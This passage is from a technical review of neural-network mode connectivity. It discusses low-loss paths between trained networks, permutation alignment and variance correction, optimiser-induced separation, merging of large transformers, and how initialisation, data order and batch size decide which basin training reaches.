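They had to adapt the order in which they moved the layers to each network's design. DDPM compresses a picture and then expands it, with direct links between matching stages, so they moved each matching pair together, from the outermost pair inwards. NanoCLIP processes pictures and text separately, so they alternated between the two halves. They also had to replace SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, because SGD often couldn't bring the loss back down. With SGD, they would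 have recorded a failure that someone might have read as evidence of disconnected solutions.

This is an existence result, since one pair of networks per model is too few to establish a pattern. Some layers also stopped slightly short of the target network's weights, so a complete path needs low loss across the remaining gap.

### Networks trained by different optimisers

In all these searches, the same optimiser produced both endpoints. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, study endpoints produced by different optimisers. They compare AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for training language models, with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Both use weight decay of strength λ. Earlier theoretical work found that if AdamW converges, no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Muon instead limits each matrix's largest singular value,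 the most it can stretch any input, to 1/λ. The two optimisers can therefore favour different solutions to the same problem.

For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the solutions within either limit form a connected set. For narrow ones, they construct training data on which the two optimisers' solutions lie in separate connected regions. A small case of their construction has two input features, x1 and x2, and two ReLU neurons. The training inputs are (0.8, 0.2), (−0.8, 1.8) and the negatives of both, and the target is always 1. Apart from reordering and rescaling the neurons, there are exactly two solutions:

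| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Function | \|x1 + x2\| | 1.25·\|x1\| |
| Incoming weights of the neurons | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1.25, 0) and (−1.25, 0) |
| Largest single weight | 1 | 1.25 |
| Length of each weight vector | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Optimiser whose limit favours it | AdamW | Muon |

These two networks differ in mechanism by any standard, since one weighs both features equally and the other ignores x2. No low-loss path connects them. As in the |x| network, each neuron must respond to one input from each opposite pair, and the two solutions divide the pairs differently. On any path between them, some neuron must at some point respond to neither input in a pair, and the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) is then at least 1/2. This is still true if the neurons in one network are swapped.

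This is a second example, after Kuditipudi and colleagues', of networks that use different inputs and lie in separate regions. It adds a reason why training might end up in one region or the other. But the separation depends on strong weight decay. In this small case, λ must be between about 0.9 and 1 for AdamW and between about 0.6 and 0.63 for Muon. At 0.1, a common setting for language models, each optimizer's limit would allow both solutions. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will converge to a solution. It only shows where solutions can lie if training does converge to one.

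The separation also depends on the network being narrow, because two spare neurons would be enough to join the solutions at zero loss, as with the shape and colour classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with about 30 million parameters, on five collections of text. Before each search, they aligned the two networks by reordering their neurons and attention heads and rotating their internal coordinates, which leaves each network's function unchanged. They then trained the path's single bend point together with the alignment. For pairs trained with AdamW, the average barrier was 0.26 to 0.45 on the straight line, depending on the text, and 0.04 to 0.06 on the bent path. For pairs trained with Muon, it was 0.18 to 0.43 on the straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 on the bent path.

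With a larger model, they connected a network trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. (They give the model's size as about 50 million parameters, but the dimensions they list imply at least 150 million.) The validation loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it never exceeded 3.55 at the five points they report in between. The structure of the weights changed steadily along the path. The stable rank of one weight matrix, a measure of how evenly it spreads its strength over different directions, rose from 61 to 140.

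So the disconnection in the two-neuron example did not appear in networks of more realistic size. Because of the alignment, these results strictly show a path from one network to a reordered copy of the other, but this matters little for the question of mechanism.

### Different functions along the same path

A search for a low-loss path constrains only the network's loss on the data it uses. The newer experiments support Wilson's point that predictions can differ along such a curve. On the layer-wise path between two ResNets, the training loss stayed about as low as at the endpoints, but the loss on test images rose well above its starting value before coming back down near the end.

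Zhang and colleagues found a change in the other direction along the path between GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text with different optimisers. For part of the path, the loss on a separate collection of stories was lower than a straight interpolation between the endpoints' losses, while the loss on Wikipedia text barely rose. The same happened with other pairs of text collections.

Both results show that behaviour can change along a low-loss path, but neither identifies a mechanism, since a network can get better or worse at unfamiliar inputs without changing how it works. The search may even introduce changes in behaviour itself, because it trains the networks between the endpoints, and these can learn any method that fits the data. To find out whether a curve can lead from one mechanism to another, researchers need endpoints whose mechanisms they already know, such as models trained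 to rely on different cues.

### Connected regions that training rarely crosses

If low-loss paths are so common, why does a training run not drift along them from one solution to another? Di Carlo and colleagues propose an answer that they call entropic confinement. Imagine a valley whose floor is perfectly level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Write y for the position along the floor and x for the distance from its centre line, and let the loss be

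L(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x²

where g(y) > 0 is the curvature, the steepness of the walls at y. The loss is zero everywhere on the centre line, so gradient descent without noise would stay wherever it started.

SGD is noisy, and the noise keeps knocking the weights off the centre line. Where they are off it, the loss is smaller if the walls are gentler, so the gradient has a component along the valley, towards the gentler part. Let T stand for the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The average value of x² is then T/g(y), and the average push along the valley is

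−½·T·g′(y)/g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley. (The version in the paper lacks the factor of ½, which affects the size of the push but not its direction.) Without noise, T is zero and the push disappears.

In the long run, the weights spend time near a point in proportion to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times as steep in the middle of the valley as at the ends, the weights spend half as much time in the middle as at the ends. A real network has many steep directions. If 20 of them steepened fourfold independently, the time spent in the middle would be lower by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

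To see whether real paths have this shape, Di Carlo and colleagues measured the curvature along their AutoNEB paths. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace. The eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace gives the total over all directions. Both rose sharply away from the endpoints. The loss dropped slightly near each end and then stayed about constant, while the curvature kept rising.

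They then placed networks at points along a path and trained them further, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps of SGD. The networks drifted towards the nearer endpoint, even where this slightly increased the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts for a force that comes from noise. Adam and SGD with momentum made the drift stronger.

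This is good evidence that the push exists along these paths, but weaker evidence that it keeps ordinary training in place. When Di Carlo and colleagues stopped returning the weights to the path, the networks moved away in other directions instead of returning to an endpoint. AutoNEB also looks for paths with low loss and ignores curvature, so paths with a smaller rise in curvature may exist between the same networks. They acknowledge that their choice of paths may bias the result, although they found a similar rise on straight lines between networks that had shared the early part of their training. That rise persisted even when the networks had shared enough training for the loss barrier to disappear, so two networks in the same linear basin can still have a region of higher curvature between them.

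Two solutions can thus be separate in two different ways. In the two-neuron example, every path between AdamW's solution and Muon's passes through high loss. Between the wide ResNets, low-loss paths exist, but noisy training tends to turn back before reaching the other end. An experimenter who only watches where training goes could wrongly conclude that no such paths exist.

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers might keep training away from solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new inputs. If so, networks with different mechanisms could stay apart in practice even if they belong to the same connected region. They did not test this. Their paths connected networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds, and nobody had checked whether those networks computed their answers differently.

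## Straight-line tests after matching the neurons of two networks

In a straight-line test, the two endpoint networks determine every network between them, whereas a search for a curved path can train the networks in the middle. The barrier on the straight line is usually high between networks trained from different random initialisations. Part of it comes from the arbitrary order of the neurons, as with the swapped |x| networks, and permutation alignment can remove that part.

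Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, once the neurons are suitably reordered, the solutions found by ordinary training are likely to lie in one linear basin, provided the networks are wide enough. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) state the conjecture for pairs, saying that if two networks are wide enough, some reordering of the second network's neurons very probably makes the barrier between them small.

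The conjecture concerns only the solutions that SGD is likely to reach. It does not hold for every solution, since no reordering of the neurons connects |x1 + x2| to 1.25·|x1| in the two-neuron example of Zhang and colleagues. If the conjecture holds for trained networks, either training nearly always finds the same algorithm, up to the order of the neurons, or different algorithms can share a linear basin.

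Entezari and colleagues' first evidence was indirect. They reordered the neurons of a single trained network and found that the barriers between the resulting copies were about as high as those between independently trained networks. One would expect this if independent runs produced reordered versions of similar solutions, though barriers can be equally high for different reasons. They also proved that a suitable reordering very probably exists for two wide networks with one hidden layer, but only at their random initial weights, before training.

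### Finding the right order

Neurons can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so researchers look for neurons in the two networks that resemble each other. For example, suppose two ReLU networks each have one input, three hidden neurons and one output, and each neuron is written as a pair (incoming weight, outgoing weight). Network A has the neurons (1, 3), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Network B has (−1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1). Both networks match the training targets, which are 5 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1.

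Weight matching pairs the neurons to minimize the sum of the squared distances between partners. The table gives the distance for every possible pair.

| | B1 (−1, 2) | B2 (2, 2) | B3 (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A2 (2, 1) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 (−2, 1) | 2 | 17 | 9 |

In the original order, the distances add up to 5 + 1 + 9 = 15. The best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 5. This pairing lowers the barrier from 3.125 to 0.0625.

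Activation matching compares the neurons' outputs on the training data. At x = 1 and x = −1, A's neurons output (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while B's output (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0). A1 matches B3 exactly and A2 matches B2 exactly, which leaves A3 with B1. Weight matching rules out this pairing because its weight distances add up to 7, but its barrier is 0.031, half as high as before. Neither method measures the loss along the line between the networks, so they may not find the ordering with the lowest barrier.

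In deeper networks, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. No fast exact method is known for solving all the layers together. *Git Re-Basin* finds an approximate solution by repeatedly solving one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

A failed match therefore doesn't show that two networks are separated. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* gives a clear example with two VGG-16 image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without alignment, the error rate on the line between them rose by about 70 percentage points. An ordering computed at the end of training cut this to between 3 and 8 points, and did the same for partly trained versions of the two networks. But weight matching applied directly to versions from before about epoch 80 found no good ordering, even though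 one existed.

The same thing happened with pruned networks, whose smallest weights had been removed in repeated rounds. The neuron ordering found for the full networks still worked on the pruned ones, and gave a lower barrier than applying weight matching directly to the pruned networks. Overall, activation matching was more reliable, although weight matching did as well on wide, fully trained networks.

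### Variance collapse

Even a good match can leave a barrier, because averaging makes signals weaker. Suppose that two paired neurons have outputs with the same variance v and a correlation of ρ. The average of their outputs has variance

v·(1 + ρ)/2

so at a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the variance disappears. If the same thing happened at each of ten layers, only about 6% would be left. The last layer would then receive nearly the same signal for every picture. *REPAIR* (2022) identifies this variance collapse as a major source of the barriers that remain after alignment.

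Its correction works on each neuron's weighted sum before the activation. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) describes how a few passes over the training data give the mean and standard deviation of each sum, and a rescaling then sets the blended network's means and standard deviations to the interpolation of the two original networks' values. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the barrier left by Singh and Jaggi's earlier matching method from 16% to 1.5%.

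The same analysis explains why *Git Re-Basin* found no barrier where Singh and Jaggi did. The networks in *Git Re-Basin* used LayerNorm, which resets the mean and variance across a layer's neurons for every input. Aligned networks with LayerNorm have fairly low barriers even without correction.

The corrected networks are not strictly on the straight line, because rescaling a neuron's input is equivalent to changing its weights. They trace a curve between the two endpoints instead. *REPAIR* acknowledges this, and adds that some such correction seems necessary at practical widths without LayerNorm. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a shared linear basin than a barrier of 1.5% suggests. It is better evidence about what caused the 16% barrier, because it shows that most of it came from weakened signals, which a simple rescaling can restore.

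### Very wide networks

Alignment works best on networks much wider than usual. Ito and colleagues note that *Git Re-Basin* had to widen ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4 before reordering the neurons removed the barrier on CIFAR-10. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still found large barriers after aligning ResNet-20 networks of standard or double width.

The usual explanation is that a wider network has more orderings of its neurons to choose from, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito and colleagues tested this by widening networks and averaging them without reordering. The table gives their average barriers at the midpoint, with the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

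| Network and data | Width | Accuracy drop, not reordered | Accuracy drop, reordered | Loss barrier, not reordered | Loss barrier, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

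In three of the four cases, the networks merged better without weight matching than with it, though the results varied a lot between pairs. Even randomly reordering the neurons before averaging did little harm. Width itself must therefore account for much of the success that researchers had credited to reordering.

Ito and colleagues computed these loss barriers after multiplying each network's outputs by a constant, chosen to give the lowest loss on a fifth of the test images. This scaling changes how confident the predictions are but not which label ranks first. Without it, the loss at the midpoint stayed well above the loss at the endpoints, so the networks were still in different linear basins by the plain definition.

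Why does averaging unrelated networks work at all? Averaging two layers and feeding them the average of two signals produces four terms. In two of them, each network's weights act on its own signal, and in the other two they act on the other network's signal. In a very wide network, trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the other network's signal mostly lies outside them, so the last two terms nearly vanish. Each layer halves what is left, and the output of layer ℓ at the midpoint is approximately

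(1/2)^ℓ · (output of A + output of B)

The merged network therefore behaves like an ensemble, a pair of networks whose predictions are averaged. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the weights responded to more directions and the effect disappeared.

This matters for the link between basins and algorithms, because an ensemble can contain two quite different algorithms. Suppose that network A contains only the shape classifier from the earlier example, in half of its ReLU neurons, and network B contains only the colour classifier, in the other half. Each has zero weights on the neurons it doesn't use. With one hidden layer and no bias terms, the blend computes

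(1−t)²·S(x) + t²·C(x)

where S and C are again the outputs of the two classifiers. Both give the correct label the highest score on the training pictures, so every blend does too, and accuracy on them never falls. At the midpoint, the outputs are half as large as in an ordinary average, and doubling them restores the confidence. These two networks would pass Ito and colleagues' test with no mechanism in common.

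Nobody has shown that the wide networks in the experiment differed in this way. They had the same design and training data and may well have learned similar features, but we can't tell from their low barriers whether they did.

Aligned networks seem to behave differently when their weights are combined. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks with LayerNorm at each of three widths and aligned them in 50 pairs. Moving a small part of the way from one network towards its partner slightly improved test accuracy, which fell again towards the midpoint. At 16 times the usual width, the best point was about a tenth of the way along, and the average gain was 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction, or towards a partner whose neurons were not aligned, gave no gain.

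Kiss and colleagues found little sign that the first network gained anything from its partner's method. The blend changed the first network's label on about 120 of the 10,000 test images, nearly always to the label that network had ranked second. About 60 of these changes corrected an error. The partner gave the correct label on 41 of those images, but an unrelated third network did so on 39. The blends' predictions also differed substantially from those of a true ensemble of the two networks.

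### Symmetries beyond reordering

Reordering does not undo rescaling, so even a perfect match can leave a barrier like the one between two points on the same branch of the hyperbola. Transformers have many more such symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, bring them into one framework:

- The neurons in each feed-forward layer can take any order, as in simpler networks.
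- So can the attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, because the layer adds up their outputs.
- Each head computes its attention scores from the product of a query matrix and a transposed key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix M, and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M, leaves that product unchanged. The matrices that determine the head's output have a similar freedom.
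- Every layer reads from and writes to a shared vector, the residual stream. Rotating this vector changes nothing if all the matrices that read from it or write to it rotate to match. (This needs a normalisation step that ignores direction, and one can rewrite LayerNorm in that form.)

Theus and colleagues first match the weights under these symmetries, then refine the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of the blended networks. They report the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained transformers, both image models and versions of GPT-2. One variant uses "soft" reorderings that mix several neurons. This can lower the loss further, but the aligned network is then no longer exactly the one that training produced.

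In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) apply the idea to published models. Their endpoints include image transformers (ViT), some of which were first trained on a larger dataset, and pairs of Pythia language models, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The table gives the loss barriers, measured on ImageNet for ViT and on Wikipedia text for the language models. A dash marks pairs with no published result for weight matching alone.

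| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-style model, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

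Weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier, and for two of the Pythia pairs it raised the barrier. These results alone would have suggested that the networks were far apart.

Earlier methods transform one network to fit the other, whereas Li and Shen transform both in the final step of their method. They prove that this adds no new alignments, because a single transformation can always replace the two. Transforming both still lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia pair and from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base, and those reductions can only come from a better search. Some of the remaining barrier may also be due to a failure of the search. OLMo's barrier of 1.53 could reflect a poor match, a difference in training, or a real difference in how the two models work.

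The smallest barriers are also larger than they seem. The barrier for the 160-million-parameter pair, which Li and Shen call near zero, is a rise of 0.18 in the loss. That raises perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by about 20%.

Perplexity also varies oddly along the path between the 6.9-billion-parameter models. It is 13.2 at one end, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along and climbs to 15.7 at the midpoint, and the second half of the path mirrors the first. The dip probably arises because the search adjusts the alignment on Wikipedia text, and so also finds blends of the two models that happen to predict that text well. Loss rises by 0.48 from the bottom of the dip to the midpoint, well over twice the reported barrier.

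Low loss on the line did not preserve the models' abilities either. On SciQ, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 83.9% and the aligned blend scored 64.4%. On a set of easier school science questions, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. The networks on the line predict Wikipedia text about as well as the endpoints but are much worse at answering questions, so they cannot all be computing their answers in the same way. Li and Shen suggest that a longer search might preserve more of these abilities.

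### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Another kind of symmetry is harder to classify. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons have deliberately different constraints, such as some weights fixed at zero or at random values. The trained networks sometimes merge without alignment, but sometimes a barrier remains, even though reordering the neurons is no longer an exact symmetry and one might expect every run to give each neuron the same role.

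Neurons with different constraints may still be interchangeable on the inputs that occur. Suppose a network has four inputs that equal u, u/10, v and v/10 on all the data. One neuron cannot receive the first input and another cannot receive the third, and the network needs one neuron to respond to u and one to v. The first neuron could respond to u through the second input, but it would need a weight of 10 instead of about 1. Weight decay penalizes such a large weight, so training will tend to make the other neuron respond to u in every run. If the second and fourth inputs were as strong as the first and third, swapping the neurons' roles would require weights only about 1.4 times as large. This tendency would then be much weaker, and separate runs could easily assign the neurons differently.

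Bürgin and colleagues express this as the smallest weights each neuron would need to do each job on the data. When every reassignment would require much larger weights, the neurons have stable identities across runs. Their paper gives conditions under which such networks can merge along a low-loss line.

This case complicates the inference from barriers to mechanisms. Two runs that assign the neurons differently give the same outputs on all the data, and an alignment that must preserve the function exactly may be unable to match them. But one run reads u from the first input and the other reads it from the second, so their outputs would differ if the two inputs ever differed. They therefore have different mechanisms by the input-feature standard, although by a looser standard they have only swapped two neurons.

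### One alignment for several networks

Most of the evidence so far concerns two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* points out that Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture is stronger than the pairwise claim people usually quote. Suppose that reordering the neurons of a network that training can find always gives another network that training can find. The formal conjecture then implies that each network has a fixed ordering that would place nearly all of the networks in a single linear basin.

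The researchers tested the stronger claim with three networks, A, B and C. They aligned A with C and B with C, then measured the barrier between A and B. If the claim were true and the matching had worked, this barrier would be as low as when A and B are aligned directly. It fell as the networks got wider, but it was still much higher than with direct alignment. The evidence supports the pairwise claim for wide networks but only weakly supports the stronger one.

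Crisostomi shows why matching networks separately in pairs can give inconsistent results. If we match a neuron in network A to one in B, match that one to a neuron in C, and match that one back to A, we may not return to the original neuron. His method, C²M³, avoids this by matching every network to one shared ordering of neurons. It improved accuracy by up to 20% when merging five networks at once.

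Another difficulty, when merging many networks, is choosing what to align each one with. *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly aligns one network with the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this makes little sense because the average of unaligned networks usually has high loss and belongs to no basin. It proposes merging in rounds instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

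*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) conjectures that solutions form a star domain, which is a weaker condition than lying in a single linear basin. A star domain is a set with at least one central point from which the straight line to any other point stays inside the set. In a five-pointed star, for example, the lines from the centre to the tips stay inside, but the line between two neighbouring tips does not. Under the conjecture, networks somewhat too narrow for a single basin still have a central solution that is linearly connected to every other trained solution after a suitable reordering of neurons.

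This is also weaker than the pairwise claim, because if every pair of networks can be aligned, any network can serve as the centre. The weaker claim would matter most at moderate widths, where two ordinary networks still have a barrier between them but a central network might connect to both without one.

If solutions form a star domain and training sometimes produces networks with different mechanisms, a missing barrier can't always mean a shared mechanism. The central solution has no barrier between it and any other solution, so if a missing barrier always meant a shared mechanism, all solutions would have the same one, including pairs with a high barrier between them. The centre must therefore be linearly connected to at least one network that works differently from it.

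## How initialisation, data order and batch size decide the basin

Neuron matching tries to bring two trained networks into one basin. Another kind of experiment trains two copies of a single network to find out when they separate and what causes it. The copies begin with identical weights, so their neurons start in the same order.

### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced this experiment. It has three steps:

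1. Train a network for k steps and copy it.
2. Train both copies to the end with different training noise, meaning different batch orders and different random changes to the images.
3. Measure the error rate at 30 points on the straight line between the finished copies.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" counted two copies of a network as sharing a linear basin if the error rate along the straight line between their weights rose less than 2 percentage points above the average of its two ends. When the copies split before any training (k = 0), only LeNet, a small network for the MNIST digits, passed this test. For the four larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from the same weights. All four passed when the copies split late enough in training.

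| Network | Data | Earliest split that left both copies in one basin | Share of training | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

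A late split also leaves the copies less time to separate, which could explain the result by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after every split, and the barriers were the same as before.

Copies in the same basin could still be far apart. Two copies of ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 finished more than half as far from each other as a network travels during the whole of training. At the moment of the split, the network was also closer to its initial weights than to its final ones. So the basin is settled while most of the journey is still ahead, at least for the two CIFAR-10 networks. (The two ImageNet networks were already closer to their final weights.)

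The points in the table refer to test error. On the training data, the ResNet-50 copies passed only with a later split, and the Inception-v3 copies did not pass at any split Frankle and colleagues tried.

### What happens in the early phase

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the experiment and tracked how the network changed. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the barrier was close to zero if the split came after two to five epochs (passes through the training data). The barrier was also close to zero with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate did not cause the result.

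To describe the network's state, they used the neural tangent kernel

κ(x, x′) = J(x)·J(x′)ᵀ

where J(x) lists how strongly each output for input x depends on each weight. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ would change the output for x, so it shows which inputs the network treats as related. It changed very quickly in the first few epochs, and slowed to a steady rate at about the time the barrier disappeared.

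Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at each stage. They trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, then switched to training a linear approximation of it, which keeps the kernel fixed. With the kernel from epoch 3 or 4, the error was at most a third of what it was with the kernel from the start of training. But the approximation didn't match 200 epochs of ordinary training until it used a kernel from somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90. The network therefore kept learning useful features long after its basin was determined.

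### Changing a single weight

In both experiments, the copies receive different training noise from the split onwards, which makes it hard to tell how large a disturbance it takes to send a network to another basin. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained both copies deterministically on the same batches, in the same order and with the same image augmentations, so two undisturbed copies finished with exactly the same weights. The researchers then changed the weights of one copy, once, and continued training.

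The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one extra random batch, a direction that training might well have taken. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers with the same relative scale in each layer as the initial weights. The size of each perturbation is given as a percentage of the size of the whole network's initial weights.

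For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training reliably led to a large barrier. So did the same change applied to a single weight, which is smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. The direction of the change made little difference at this stage, since both kinds of perturbation produced high barriers. Barriers were much lower when the change came 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps (roughly a third of an epoch). Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% still produced a barrier.

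*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already reported a similar sensitivity. Changing one first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows made the trained networks vary about as much as other sources of randomness did. Kwok and colleagues added the barrier measurements and showed how quickly the sensitivity fades.

In the two-weight network, the sign of a + w at initialisation determines which branch of the hyperbola training reaches. Training that starts from a = 0.5 and w = −0.4999 ends near (1, 1). Lowering the initial w by 0.0002 makes it end near (−1, −1), on the other branch. The same change hardly matters once the weights have reached (0.9, 0.9).

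This example shows that the effect is possible, but real networks may diverge for other reasons. In the example, the sum a + w grows exponentially near the dividing line. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20, both in the distance between the copies and in the barrier, but found none.

### Are the separated copies just reordered?

Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies have learned different functions. They used weight matching to test whether the small change had only led the copies to assign the same jobs to different neurons, and the matching did not lower the barriers at all. They think it is unlikely that the matching missed an alignment, because it usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks that started from different random weights.

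This is reasonable but not conclusive. Weight matching can miss a good ordering, as it did for the partly trained VGG-16 networks, and Kwok and colleagues stopped after about 64 epochs, before their networks had fully converged. For their transformers, weight matching never produced a reordering, so the test provides little evidence there.

Kwok and colleagues also compared the outputs of the last residual block on 1,000 images using angular CKA, which doesn't depend on finding an alignment. Angular CKA expresses centred kernel alignment as an angle, from zero for matching outputs to a right angle for unrelated ones. The angle was larger after earlier and bigger perturbations. It also rose with the barrier, but was still above zero for pairs with no barrier.

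Combining the two copies into an ensemble helps most when they make different mistakes. For ResNet-20, ensembles were more accurate when the angle was larger, which suggests that the differences between the copies affected their predictions. But ensembles of vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 were not more accurate at larger angles.

### Initial weights and data order

Training is deterministic once the initial weights and all the training noise are fixed, so together they determine the basin. Whether either one alone determines it depends on the network and the task.

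For the smallest networks, the initial weights are enough to determine the basin. LeNet's copies stayed in one basin from the start, and Frankle and colleagues cite Nagarajan and Kolter, who had trained small MNIST networks from the same initial weights on separate halves of the data and still found no barrier. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) starts with an even simpler case, logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layer. Its loss is convex, so there should be no barrier even between networks trained from different initialisations.

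They then added complications one at a time, always training two copies from the same initial weights with different noise. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons still had almost no barrier. More layers, more complex datasets and convolution all raised it. In a convolutional layer, unlike an ordinary one, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. Restricting neurons to small patches had little effect, but sharing weights raised the barrier.

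For networks of practical size, data order matters mostly early in training. After the first few percent of training on CIFAR-10, or the first fifth on ImageNet, reshuffling the remaining data usually doesn't change which basin the network ends up in.

### Batch size

Batch size could affect the basin in two ways. First, larger batches make gradients less noisy (quadrupling the batch size halves the random error in each gradient), so different batch orders would push two copies of a network apart less. Second, batch size could change how much a given disturbance grows during the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues' experiment measures only the second effect, because both copies train on the same batches.

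Kwok and colleagues report conflicting effects of batch size. In their main text, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 made ResNet-20 more stable, but in their appendix, larger batches led to higher barriers. The comparison would be hard to interpret even if the results agreed, because the runs with larger batches took 10,000 steps instead of 25,000 while processing more images in total.

There is little evidence for the first effect either. Both Kwok and colleagues and *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) cite Altıntaş and colleagues as showing that larger batches counteract training noise. But Altıntaş and colleagues report in their appendix that batch size had no significant effect. One of their results does fit the claim. For a two-layer network without activation functions, trained with Adam at a high learning rate, the barrier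 was 0.11 percentage points with batches of 30,000 and 1.30 with batches of 1,024. It is still unclear whether batch size has much effect on which basin a network reaches.

### The dispute about sharp minima

An older and better-known claim about batch size concerns the shape of the minimum that training finds. Keskar and colleagues argued in 2017 that large batches lead to sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply on all sides, that small batches lead to flat ones, and that flat minima do better on new data. The usual explanation is that the extra noise of small batches pushes the weights towards gentler slopes, and Di Carlo and colleagues review several later papers that support it.

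Dinh and colleagues objected in the same year that one can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing what the network computes. The two-weight network makes this easy to see. At any solution, the curvature in the steepest direction is

2·(a² + w²)

which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (1/4, 4). Both solutions compute f(x) = x on every input, so they do equally well on new data, but one is eight times as sharp as the other. Sharpness measured this way cannot by itself explain how well a network generalises.

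Di Carlo and colleagues accept that this may make curvature a poor guide to generalisation, but they point out that SGD responds to the actual curvature, whatever function the weights compute. The objection therefore does not affect claims about where noisy training tends to go. Small batches could favour flat minima even if flatness were unrelated to performance on new data.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, the question of which basin a network reaches stays open, because sharpness is a property of one solution and sharing a basin is a relation between two. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally sharp but lie on separate branches of the hyperbola, while (1, 1) and (1/4, 4) lie on the same branch despite differing greatly in sharpness.

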